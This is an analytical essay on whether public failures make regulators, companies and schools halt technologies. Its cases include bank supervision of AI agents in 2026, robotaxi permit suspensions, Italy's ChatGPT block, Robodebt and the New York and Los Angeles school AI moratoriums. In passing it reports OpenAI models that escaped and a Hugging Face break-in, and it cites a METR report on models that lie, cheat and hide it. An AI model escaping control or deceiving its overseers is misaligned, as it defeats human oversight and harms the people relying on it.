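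Reuters reports that US banks were already blocking outside agents when they began to examine their own, and it attributes only the examination to the escaped OpenAI models. The blocks were separate from the Hugging Face incident. A headline that banks are "reining in" agents can refer to either move, so readers can easily mistake the blocks for evidence that the summer's incidents drove banks away from AI, even though the banks that shut out customers' agents kept running their own.

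The blocks do stop a use of AI, but by customers rather than by the banks themselves. They are an overreaction only if a narrower restriction would work. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for secure logins, thinks that limiting or blocking access is right until agents can carry verifiable digital credentials. An agent could then prove which customer had authorised it and for which payments, and the bank could refuse everything else. Until then, banks can't stop rogue agents without also blocking legitimate ones.

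That justification holds only until reliable digital credentials are common. The European Union has told its member states to offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, with banks accepting it by 2027, although the European Commission doubts that every country will be on time. The United States has left digital identity to the states, and Shikiar says that most people with a mobile driving licence don't know what to do with it. Banks also have a commercial reason to keep customers inside their own apps. If they went on blocking agents after reliable credentials became common, the charge of overreaction would be much more convincing.

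### American supervisors: guidance that left agents out

The three federal agencies that had supervised the crypto pause revised their guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Model risk is the danger that a bank loses money or harms customers because a model is wrong, as when a credit-scoring model underestimates defaults, or because staff misuse it. Banks had come to use the agencies' previous guidance, from 2011, as the standard way to check their models.

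OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". They expected the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They said it was not enforceable and that examiners would not criticise a bank for departing from it. They planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI.

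An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers have to resolve many concerns about AI agents themselves. The complaint is fair, but banks went ahead with agents in 2026 even though the agencies had no settled view on them. In 2022, when the FDIC had no settled view on crypto, it had asked banks to wait. Missing guidance stops a bank only if the bank needs an answer before it can start.

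According to sources in The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (June 2026), the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks during routine examinations to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening. Examiners wanted to know what data the systems could reach, who had the authority to shut them down, and how the bank would leave a supplier whose system had failed. The sources said supervisors were gathering information and not restricting particular uses.

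By October the questions had become more pointed. Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported that three top US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed AI, whether they used agents in cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The questions put pressure on banks because a bad answer might lead to criticism later. But these banks already used agents and kept using them, whereas the FDIC had sent its crypto questions mostly to banks that had not yet launched their crypto services.

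The OCC went further in the autumn and gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI. The OCC (2026) calls the technology "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. It supports the "reasonable adoption" of AI and tells examiners not to treat it as a separate category of risk. A bank would therefore manage a faulty lending agent as it would any other credit or compliance risk. The OCC also recommends matching controls to the damage an agent could do, however sophisticated the agent is. A simple program that can move money may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

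The framework is sensible and fits what the banks were already doing. It is also gentle, with many measures that banks "may" or "could" take, and the OCC expects to keep revising it.

### Pressure for stricter supervision

State attorneys general wanted more and appealed to Congress. Pape (2026) reported the appeal on 24 September in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasting it with the federal agencies' decision to leave agentic AI out of their guidance. The OCC's framework has since filled part of that gap, but it sets no binding rules and covers only the banks that the OCC supervises. About a week before the appeal, state banking agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, had received their own AI questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

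Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat called on federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks formally. She said the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks. The crypto pause depended on supervisors' freedom to pressure banks by letter. With these policies, the agencies had limited that freedom before any AI agent escaped.

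### Britain, the euro area and India

European supervisors were more openly worried. In July the Bank of England and the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for dangers to the whole financial system, issued reports on the risks of AI models to financial institutions, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). The same month the European Central Bank (ECB) directed the large banks it supervises to find their security weaknesses, identify their most critical computer systems and improve their cyber defences. EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that in December the ECB was reviewing the action plans the banks had submitted.

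By October both central banks were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, which set out how to restore systems after a successful attack. Anand and colleagues found that supervisors feared serious disruption in financial markets would come sooner than they had expected, and a senior executive at a large European bank was worried about major damage within six months. The Bank of England was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). In a stress test, a regulator describes a crisis and checks whether firms would survive it.

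In November Cornelia Holthausen, an ECB official, warned that rapid advances in AI posed multiple risks to financial stability. The ECB told banks to make themselves harder to attack and quicker to recover. A bank could follow all of these instructions while using more AI, although the headline of Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026) suggests that a supervisor was about to call a halt.

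India's central bank came closest to a prohibition. Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) describes its June draft, which would bar banks from using any AI model they could not shut down immediately if it produced harmful or erroneous results. Judging by the Wolters Kluwer survey, such a rule would be a problem for quite a few American banks. The draft came before the Hugging Face disclosure, so it was not a reaction to it.

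### No sign of a supervisory pause

There is no public record of a bank supervisor ordering a bank to stop or pause its use of AI after the 2026 incidents. American officials did intervene urgently in April, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of Wall Street banks to discuss the cyber risks of Anthropic's new model, Mythos. American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model* reports that the two officials wanted to make sure the banks took precautions to protect their systems.

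Pauses can stay hidden for a while, as the FDIC's crypto letters did for about a year and a half. Less than five months passed between the Hugging Face disclosure and early December 2026, so a few confidential letters about AI could exist. A wide pause would be harder to hide, because bankers have described their supervisors' questions to reporters in some detail, and an order to stop using agents would have been a much bigger story.

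The American record can't show whether supervisors refrained from a pause because of the nature of AI or because of their own politics. Since 2025 people who disliked the crypto pause have run the American agencies, and the administration wants banks to adopt AI. Officials with Gruenberg's outlook might have answered the same incidents with pause letters. The European record is more useful. The ECB and the Bank of England were alarmed, had the power to restrict banks and did not answer to the Trump administration, and they too chose stronger defences over a pause.

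### Adoption before and after

The most direct test would compare the share of banks using AI before and after July 2026 in the same survey. No such pair of figures exists yet, and the available figures can't replace it.

| Figure | When | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 2024 | British financial firms using any kind of AI |
| Nearly 90 percent | September 2026 | Large euro-area banks using generative AI |

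The British figure comes from a Bank of England survey. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, gave the euro-area figure in a speech on 30 September 2026. The difference between 75 and nearly 90 percent doesn't prove that adoption kept growing through the incidents, because the two figures cover different countries, kinds of firm and kinds of AI. Lagarde's figure may also come from data that banks supplied before July.

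Even a perfect pair of figures would miss most halts, because a bank that uses generative AI for 400 tasks and abandons 40 of them after an incident still counts as a user. At nearly 90 percent, the measure has little room to rise, and it would fall only if banks gave up generative AI altogether. If the data are recent, Lagarde's figure rules out the strongest version of the claim for the euro area, that most large banks had dropped the technology by the autumn.

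She said that most current uses at banks involve limited autonomy, but that agents are beginning to take on more discretion, for example in trading strategies. This suggests that banks are not retreating from agents.

Banks' own announcements warrant more caution. Alexander and Xiao (2026) warn in *An agentic bank?* that there is no clear definition of an agentic bank and no way to gauge the return on the investment. One bank may use "agent" for a chatbot that fills in a form, while another uses it only for software that can approve a loan. The number of "agents in use" could therefore rise even as banks delegate less authority to software. Better evidence would be the number of tasks that agents complete without human approval, measured in the same banks each quarter, but banks don't publish that.

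### Insurance as a private brake

Insurers could in principle get banks to drop risky uses of AI, which supervisors have not done. If insurers refuse to cover losses caused by AI, a bank has to bear those losses itself, and its board may decide that a use is no longer worth the risk. There was a small precedent in crypto, where some insurers denied or limited cover for firms with ties to FTX after it collapsed.

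Insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, whose standard policy wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. In late 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at the time. These steps came before the Hugging Face incident and seemed to be a response to lawsuits and the difficulty of pricing a new risk. American Banker's opinion article cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, though from a tiny base, since ChatGPT did not exist in 2021.

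There is no clear public example of a bank dropping an AI system because it could not insure the system. The Verisk exclusions apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries, damaged property and some advertising claims. A bank whose agent wrongly rejects loans or sends money to the wrong account would seek cover under other policies, such as professional liability or cyber insurance. A large bank can also absorb many losses without insurance.

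Small banks are more exposed because they buy most of their AI from suppliers and often require those suppliers to carry insurance. A supplier that can't get cover could lose the contract. But insurers may prefer to set conditions rather than refuse cover. When ransomware claims rose around 2021, many cyber insurers began requiring customers to protect logins with a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, and kept selling policies to those that did. If an insurer asked a bank for proof of a working kill switch, it would add to the pressure from examiners, but the bank could keep its AI agents.

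## Stopping a product outright: driverless cars, chatbots, schools and welfare systems

Bank supervisors asked banks about AI in 2026 but are not known to have ordered any bank to stop using it. Outside banking, companies, regulators and governments have withdrawn particular systems, some for a few weeks and some permanently. A few of these were fixed formulas, not AI in today's sense, but officials used them to make decisions about people, and their failures were just as public.

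### Uber's test cars

An Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The next day, Uber stopped testing self-driving cars on public roads in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto. Eight days after the death, Governor Doug Ducey, who had welcomed Uber's cars to Arizona in 2016, suspended the company's permission to test there. Uber closed its Arizona programme in May and cut about 300 jobs. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, so the criminal case put no restriction on the company.

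The stop lasted nine months. In December 2018 Uber returned to the roads in Pittsburgh with Pennsylvania's approval and much stricter limits: two employees in each car, weekday daylight only, and no faster than 25 miles an hour. It never resumed testing in Arizona. Two years later it sold the division to Aurora, another self-driving company. By then Uber was trying to turn a profit after a bad pandemic year, and the division was expensive, so the crash was at most part of the reason for the sale.

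*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a "sector-wide de-escalation" after the death, but Toyota and nuTonomy, a Boston start-up, paused their tests only briefly. That December, Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, opened a paid ride service in the Phoenix suburbs, including Tempe. By 2025 Uber, which had given up developing the technology itself, was offering rides in Waymo's cars through its own app in Austin and Atlanta.

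### Cruise's permits

On 2 October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian in a collision. Twenty-two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to test without a driver and to offer its cars to the public, but let it keep its permit to test with a safety driver (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). California requires a permit for each stage of driverless operation, and the DMV can suspend one immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public.

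The department's two main reasons were that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED reported that Cruise had failed to disclose the full details of the collision. Waymo had not been involved, and it kept its permits. The suspension fits its cause quite closely and is hard to call an overreaction, because it applied only to the firm that had withheld information, and only to its cars with nobody at the wheel.

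The DMV set no end date and told Cruise what it would have to do to get the permits back. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every other state. In 2024 it began testing again in a few cities with safety drivers, but it never got the two California permits back. On 10 December 2024 GM (2024) announced that it would stop paying for Cruise's robotaxi work, citing the time and money needed to expand and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market". GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

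GM's announcement does not mention the collision, and AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024) described Cruise as a money-losing unit, which it had been long before the crash. But the market had become more competitive partly because of the suspension, since Waymo kept carrying passengers for the 13 months in which Cruise could not. A richer or more patient owner might have waited for the permits, and GM might have kept funding Cruise for longer without the suspension.

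Waymo's growth since then is the best evidence that the collision did not put cities or passengers off driverless cars. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reported public service in 14 cities in September 2026. In California, where Cruise lost its permits, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, about 51,000 a day. That was a record, according to Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026), although Waymo now drives nearly half of its miles without a passenger. In October Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride.

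### Seventeen events and the incidents that followed

Abraham and colleagues tried to measure how events like these affect the number of driverless-car incidents. They used the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, which held 75 such incidents between July 2014 and February 2025. They chose 17 events: three fatal crashes, eight actions by regulators, three company decisions and three launches of new services. For each event, they compared the average monthly number of incidents in the six months before and after it.

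Each month's count was expressed as its distance from the long-run average in standard deviations, with one standard deviation equal to a little under one incident a month. The figure for the Tempe death was minus 0.68, so the database recorded fewer incidents in the six months after it than in the six months before. The figure for Cruise's decision to pause was plus 0.37.

None of the 17 changes was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The researchers' predictions of whether incidents would rise or fall were no better than guesswork. Incidents fell after only three of the eight events expected to reduce them and rose after three of the nine expected to increase them.

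This does not prove that crashes and regulators make little difference, because the data are far too thin. The database has no incidents in 57 percent of the months and never more than four in one month. If incidents fell from their usual rate of about 0.6 a month to zero, the drop would be about 0.7 standard deviations. With only six months on each side, a test of this kind has a four-in-five chance of detecting a change only if the change is about 1.8 standard deviations. So it would probably miss an event that ended driverless-car incidents altogether, and the correction for 17 tests makes a detection even less likely.

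The 17 results are not independent either. Uber's crash and suspension both happened in March 2018, so the study compares the same months twice and gets minus 0.68 both times.

Abraham and colleagues offer a more interesting explanation for the result. They think companies respond to a crash so quickly that the shock and the response both fall within the next six months and cancel out. That may well be right, but the study can't support it because it could hardly have found an effect.

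The database also tracks news coverage more than collisions. California makes companies report every collision of a test car to the DMV, and the monthly figures from the two sources are barely correlated (0.12). After Cruise's suspension, the collisions it reported to the DMV fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, while the incident database recorded an increase because the story was in the news. The claim about halts concerns how many organisations gave up driverless cars, which neither source counts.

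### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing the data of people in Italy. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. Ten days before the order, a bug had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of a small share of subscribers. The Garante cited the leak, but most of its objections concerned how the product normally worked. It said that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on so much personal data, that the chatbot gave false information about people, and that nothing kept children under 13 from using it.

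Italy's regulator got its power to block ChatGPT from the EU's general data protection law, which predates ChatGPT by years. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so any member state's regulator could act on its own, but no other member state's regulator blocked ChatGPT.

In April the Garante published its conditions for the service's return, and OpenAI restored it on 28 April. OpenAI had added a notice explaining how it used personal data, a form for objecting to the use of that data in training, and a question about age on the welcome page. The stop lasted four weeks, too short to count as a halt. The Garante kept investigating and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI said it would appeal.

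The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block to study the output of programmers in Italy on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They found that output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, more people in Italy started using tools that hide a user's location. Some of the programmers had presumably got around the block, so determined users went without the chatbot for less than the four weeks it lasted.

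The Garante used the same power against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, after the company told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. The 2023 order gave the Garante leverage because OpenAI wanted to return to Italy and was willing to change its product, but a company that does not care about the Italian market has no reason to bargain.

### Robodebt and the exam-grade formula

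The Australian government took more than three years to stop a system that was plainly failing. From 2016 its welfare agency used an automated scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The software spread a person's annual income, taken from tax office records, evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Benefits depend on what someone earns in each fortnight, so this gave wrong answers for anyone with irregular work.

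Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, when she earns nothing. The software averages her annual income of $26,000 to $1,000 a fortnight, so it counts $1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight she was on benefits. The agency would then send her a debt notice and leave her to prove it wrong, often with payslips from years before.

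By January 2017 newspapers were full of such stories. In March a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the ruling set no public precedent because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The scheme continued until a Federal Court case, brought with the help of legal aid lawyers, ended it. In November 2019, shortly before the hearing, the government dropped debts based on averaging alone and conceded that the debt in that case was unlawful.

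The following May, the government promised to refund about 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, condemned the scheme in 2023 as neither fair nor legal. The government never brought the method back.

England's exams regulator, Ofqual, dropped its grading formula in four days. The summer 2020 exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic, so teachers submitted a predicted grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. The predictions were generous and Ofqual did not trust them, so it mostly used the rankings and fitted each school's pupils to a spread of grades based on that school's recent results. A brilliant pupil therefore had little chance of a top grade if nobody at the school had earned one in the previous three years. Very small classes kept their teachers' predicted grades, which helped private schools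 because small classes are common there.

When pupils received their A-level results on 13 August, Ofqual had lowered almost 40 percent of the grades their teachers had given. Protests began at once, and on 17 August Ofqual and the education secretary dropped the formula and gave pupils their teachers' grades if these were higher.

Both governments were judging their own systems, so something else must explain why England stopped sooner. England's pupils all got their results on the same morning, and many were about to lose university places. Teachers' grades were also ready as a replacement. Robodebt's victims received their letters one at a time over three years, many of them were poor, and dropping the scheme meant giving up savings that the government had already counted in its budget. No regulator with power over the system forced either government to stop, whereas the DMV forced Cruise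 to.

### A hospital that switched off its sepsis alerts

The University of Michigan's hospital turned off an AI warning system in April 2020. The system scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and alerted staff when the score was high. It was made by Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software. When Covid-19 changed the mix of patients, the alerts became so frequent and so often wrong that the hospital's own committee for clinical AI deactivated them. It is unclear how long they stayed off.

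This was a quiet decision, and the system's failures became public a year later, in June 2021, when researchers at the university published a study of almost 28,000 of the hospital's patients from before the pandemic. The system had missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it had raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients admitted. Epic disputed the method. Hundreds of other hospitals used the same product, and there was no general withdrawal. Epic revised the model the next year and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

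No regulator took part. Hospitals could buy and run the tool without approval from the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews many other medical devices, so each hospital had to discover the weakness for itself. Michigan had an expert committee to check such tools. A small hospital without one might not have noticed that its alerts had stopped making sense.

### One firm at a time

| System | Who stopped it | How long | What ended the stop |
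|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test cars | Uber, then Arizona's governor | Nine months, for good in Arizona | Pennsylvania allowed limited testing |
| Cruise's driverless cars in California | California DMV | Until the company gave up, 13 months later | Nothing: GM ended the funding |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Data protection authority | Four weeks | OpenAI met the authority's conditions |
| Robodebt | Australian government, facing a court case | For good | Nothing |
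| Exam-grade formula | Ofqual and the education secretary | For good | Nothing |
| Sepsis alerts at Michigan | The hospital | From April 2020, length unclear | Unclear |

Every stop in the table, including the halts of Uber, Cruise, Robodebt and the exam formula, applied to one company's product or one agency's system. Waymo kept driving, Italians could still use other chatbots, Australia kept its other automated checks on benefits, and hospitals elsewhere kept the same sepsis alerts. None of these cases shows a whole technology going out of use after a few visible failures.

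The law partly explains the pattern. California issues permits to companies, so the natural penalty for a dangerous company is to suspend its permit. The Garante also addressed its 2023 order to a single company, OpenAI. To stop all driverless cars, California would have needed to change its rules or suspend several companies that had done nothing wrong, and those companies would have sued.

Regulators also need someone they can order to stop. Abraham and colleagues contrast driverless cars, which a few identifiable companies run under permits, with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI). People had copied deepfake software thousands of times before any government took an interest, and no regulator can recall it. The study found that deepfake incidents rose above their earlier level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months it covered. A change in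 TikTok's rules in August 2020 was one of the few measures followed by a clear improvement. The researchers estimated the use of deepfake tools from the popularity of eight software projects, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the difference in who can be ordered to stop does not depend on them. ChatGPT was easy to block in Italy because OpenAI ran it on its own computers, whereas nobody could have blocked a model that people had already downloaded.

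When one company's product fails, regulators also have less reason to worry about the public losing a service, because customers can often switch to a competitor's product, as they did with robotaxis. A halt across a whole technology would require people to conclude that the competing products were just as bad.

These are also the cases that became well known. If a hundred small hospitals each dropped an AI tool without telling anyone, that would be a much broader halt, but this list would not include it.

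### The school bans of 2023

Schools were among the first organisations to block a chatbot. Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest school district in the United States, blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release. New York City, the largest, blocked it the same month at schools' request, according to Government Technology, and confirmed the block in January. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* reports that the department cited "negative impacts on student learning" and worries about safety and accuracy. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland also introduced bans.

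New York's block on ChatGPT was less strict than the headlines suggested, because schools could ask for access. The site joined a restricted list that also included YouTube, Netflix and Roblox. Banks (2023), then the city's schools chancellor, announced the reversal in May in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*. He said the "knee-jerk fear and risk" had overlooked what the technology could do for pupils and teachers, although he also thought the early caution was justified. By August, Los Angeles was considering a looser policy too.

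The block on ChatGPT lasted about five months and stopped its use in schools that did not ask for access. No incident had caused the block. Teachers could see that the chatbot wrote passable essays, so the product was working as its makers intended. Like the banks that restricted ChatGPT in the same months, the schools allowed it once they had a policy for using it.

### The school bans of 2026

The second round, on 2 September 2026, is a much bigger problem for the pattern because it covers generative AI as a whole. In *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), the NYC Mayor's Office announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools used by pupils, from the city's classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade (mostly age 13). It covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the school system. Hours later, Los Angeles blocked generative AI on district devices for all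 its roughly 378,000 pupils.

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Pupils up to eighth grade | All pupils |
| High schools | Five pilot programmes for up to 50,000 pupils | Blocked |
| Exceptions or limits | Exceptions for pupils with disabilities, pupils learning English and career courses | Applies to district devices |
| Planned length | The 2026–27 school year | The 2026–27 school year |
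| Next step | A coalition of parents, teachers, experts and officials will report | A committee will advise the school board by the end of the year |

New York's teachers can still use AI to plan lessons, and its high-school pilots have tight limits, such as 20 minutes a week with a maths coach. The city also banned companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, for every age group.

Mamdani's reason was that he had yet to see a study showing that AI helps pupils in elementary and middle school, apart from research paid for by companies that stood to profit, according to the transcript published by the NYC Mayor's Office (2026). But the evidence is mixed. Some studies have found that personalised AI tutors improve learning, while others have linked AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking, as Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) notes.

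Public AI failures played a minor part. In the city's announcement, Jo Anne Simon, a state assemblymember, cited a recent report by the research group METR on OpenAI models that lie, cheat and hide it, and she praised the city for "pumping the brakes". But the many others in the announcement mostly talked about children's thinking, screen time and the influence of technology companies. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) traces both policies to parents' concern about technology in schools.

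The sequence of events in New York, as described in Mills Rodrigo's *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026), looks like a political campaign. In March the city proposed mild rules that left most decisions about pupils' use of AI to individual teachers. Parents objected, a coalition of teachers, parents and students was already demanding a complete moratorium, and in June Samuels admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". The city paused software purchases over the summer and announced the ban in September. In Los Angeles the decision surprised even officials, and LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026) reports that the school board had not expected it.

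The school bans are the clearest halts of AI so far, but they don't support the claim that incidents lead to halts. They are broad because the objection applies to every company's product. If a school's AI tutor had leaked pupils' records, the district could have bought a different tutor. But if parents think a child learns less when a machine helps to write the essay, a better machine doesn't solve the problem. From 2019 onwards, San Francisco and other American cities passed similarly broad bans on police use of facial recognition. These applied whichever company sold the software, because many opponents objected to mass surveillance even when the software worked.

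Schools can also do without AI more easily than banks can, because they taught children to read before chatbots existed and a district that blocks a chatbot loses no revenue.

It is difficult to say whether the bans are an overreaction, because no single failure prompted them, but their breadth can be compared with the stated reasons. New York's ban fits its reasoning fairly well, since the mayor's argument concerns younger children, and older ones get classes about AI and a few supervised uses. The Los Angeles ban is harder to justify. According to K-12 Dive, the district had previously given access to approved tools only to pupils aged 13 or over who had completed lessons in digital citizenship, so the new rule mostly took AI away from teenagers, for whom the case against it is weaker.

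School bans may also prevent less AI use than they appear to. Klein reports that a real ban is very difficult because companies are building generative AI into so many of the digital tools that schools already use. A block on district laptops also doesn't affect phones at home, where pupils do much of the writing that worries teachers.

The moratoriums are three months old, long enough to count as halts, and both expire with the school year unless the districts renew them. In 2023 New York could reverse its ban with an opinion article because few people had campaigned for it. Organised groups now regard the moratoriums as their victory, and Mills Rodrigo expects them to fight any retreat. The idea is spreading to Chicago, where school board candidates are signing a pledge to support a three-year moratorium. In August the federal education department said that limits on devices in schools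 are ultimately a local decision, so for now each district can decide.

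## Narrow laws written after a particular failure

Japanese legislators wrote their crypto rules after two thefts, aimed them mostly at the weaknesses the thieves had exploited, and let exchanges stay open. Los Angeles, by contrast, blocked every company's generative AI in its schools, though no particular accident had prompted the decision. FTX's collapse later tested Japan's rules unusually well, because the company ran a small exchange in Tokyo under Japanese law and a much larger one in the Bahamas outside it, and both stopped paying out to customers in the same week.

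### Japan after Mt. Gox and Coincheck

No Japanese agency supervised crypto exchanges when Mt. Gox went bankrupt in February 2014. A panel advising the Financial Services Agency (FSA) proposed rules in December 2015, parliament passed them in May 2016, and they took effect on 1 April 2017. Exchanges had to register with the FSA, hold at least 10 million yen of capital (about $90,000) and check their customers' identities. They also had to keep customers' money and coins apart from their own, and hire an outside accountant every year to confirm that they did. Parliament was responding both to Mt. Gox and to pressure between governments to stop money laundering through crypto. Chambers' *Blockchain 2023* (2023) calls Japan the first country with a regulatory framework for crypto.

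The law let existing businesses keep operating while the FSA considered their applications. Coincheck had applied in September 2017 and was still waiting in January 2018, when thieves took its customers' NEM. It had kept the coins in a wallet connected to the internet, without multi-signature approval, which requires several keys for each transfer. At the time of the theft, Japanese law already required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own, but it had no strict rule on storage, and the FSA had not finished checking Coincheck.

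The FSA issued its first improvement order three days after the theft and sent in inspectors that week. An improvement order leaves a business open but requires it to file a plan and report on its progress. In March 2018 the FSA disciplined seven exchanges and suspended two of them for a month, including one where a senior employee had taken customers' bitcoin for himself. In June it issued improvement orders to six registered exchanges, including bitFlyer, one of the country's largest. Coincheck paid its customers about 46 billion yen from its own funds, roughly four-fifths of the coins' value when they were stolen. The brokerage Monex bought the company.

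The exchanges also set up a self-regulatory body, which writes detailed rules, screens new coins and inspects its members. The FSA approved it in October 2018. A month earlier, thieves had taken about 7 billion yen from Zaif, even though the exchange was registered and the FSA had already ordered it to improve twice that year.

Parliament amended the law in 2019, and the new version took effect on 1 May 2020. An exchange must keep at least 95 percent of its customers' coins offline. For any coins it keeps online, it must own an equal amount of the same currency and store that offline. It must also put customers' cash in a trust. If the exchange fails, customers have first claim on the coins it holds for them.

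Suppose customers own 1,000 bitcoins. The exchange can keep up to 50 of them online to pay withdrawals, but it must set aside 50 of its own offline. If a hacker takes all 50 online coins, the exchange can replace them from its reserve and still return 1,000. If the owner secretly lends 600 to an affiliate, the accountant will find 600 missing when comparing the customers' balances with the wallets. The reserve is a cost to the exchange because it can't sell or lend those 50 coins.

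### What FTX's customers in Japan got back

FTX came to Japan through Liquid, a Tokyo exchange that had lost more than $90 million to hackers in August 2021. FTX lent Liquid $120 million, bought it in 2022 and turned its Japanese business into FTX Japan.

On 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, Japanese regulators ordered FTX Japan to suspend its business and keep its assets in the country. The Paypers reports that they later extended the suspension to 9 March 2023, and that the exchange held about 19.6 billion yen in cash (roughly $145 million) and more than $138 million in crypto when it shut. Withdrawals resumed on 21 February 2023, just over three months after the bankruptcy. Customers had to confirm their balances and collect their assets through Liquid's website, according to The Block's *FTX Japan to resume crypto and fiat withdrawals on Feb. 21* (2023).

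FTX Japan was the first company in the group to resume withdrawals, according to Blockworks' *FTX Japan Becomes First in Group To Resume Withdrawals*. Its customers received their own coins and yen, while customers of the main exchange got a claim in dollars.

| Customer with one bitcoin | FTX Japan | FTX's main exchange |
|---|---|---|
| First chance to get anything back | February 2023 | February 2025 |
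| What the customer received | One bitcoin, worth about $24,000 that day | About $20,000 in cash |

The $20,000 is based on the roughly 120 percent that FTX's estate paid on claims of up to $50,000. A Japanese customer who kept that bitcoin until February 2025 could have sold it for more than $90,000.

CoinGeek credits Japan's rules on separating customers' assets and storing them offline for FTX Japan's ability to resume withdrawals, and those rules are the best explanation. FTX Japan still had its customers' coins, whereas the main exchange had almost none of the bitcoin it owed. FTX Japan's lawyers also concluded that under Japanese law the customers' assets did not belong to the bankrupt company. BNN Bloomberg (2023) wrote that the resumption could mark a victory for Japan's regulator.

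The comparison is imperfect because FTX had owned Liquid for only about seven months and Liquid's customer assets were still largely in its own systems, so Bankman-Fried's staff may have had less opportunity to use them. The order to keep assets in Japan was also well timed, because the parent was desperate for cash, but it would have achieved little if the coins had already gone to Alameda.

### Japan's rules since FTX

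The FSA could issue that order only because FTX Japan also offered derivatives (contracts for betting on a coin's price), which brought it under securities law. The regulator had no such power over an exchange that only bought and sold coins. Parliament extended the power to those exchanges in June 2025 and gave the government a year to bring the change into force. This was a narrow fix made in response to FTX, even though FTX's customers in Japan had fared well after the collapse.

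The rules did not stop theft. In May 2024, hackers whom American and Japanese police later linked to North Korea took about 4,500 bitcoins from DMM Bitcoin, worth 48 billion yen or about $305 million. They had broken into a company that supplied DMM's wallet software, then altered a genuine transfer request. DMM's parent group supplied the money to replace the coins, so customers did not lose theirs, but the exchange closed and moved its accounts to a competitor in 2025. Offline keys protect against an intruder who gets into a server, as at Mt. Gox and Coincheck, but offer less protection when staff approve a tampered transfer.

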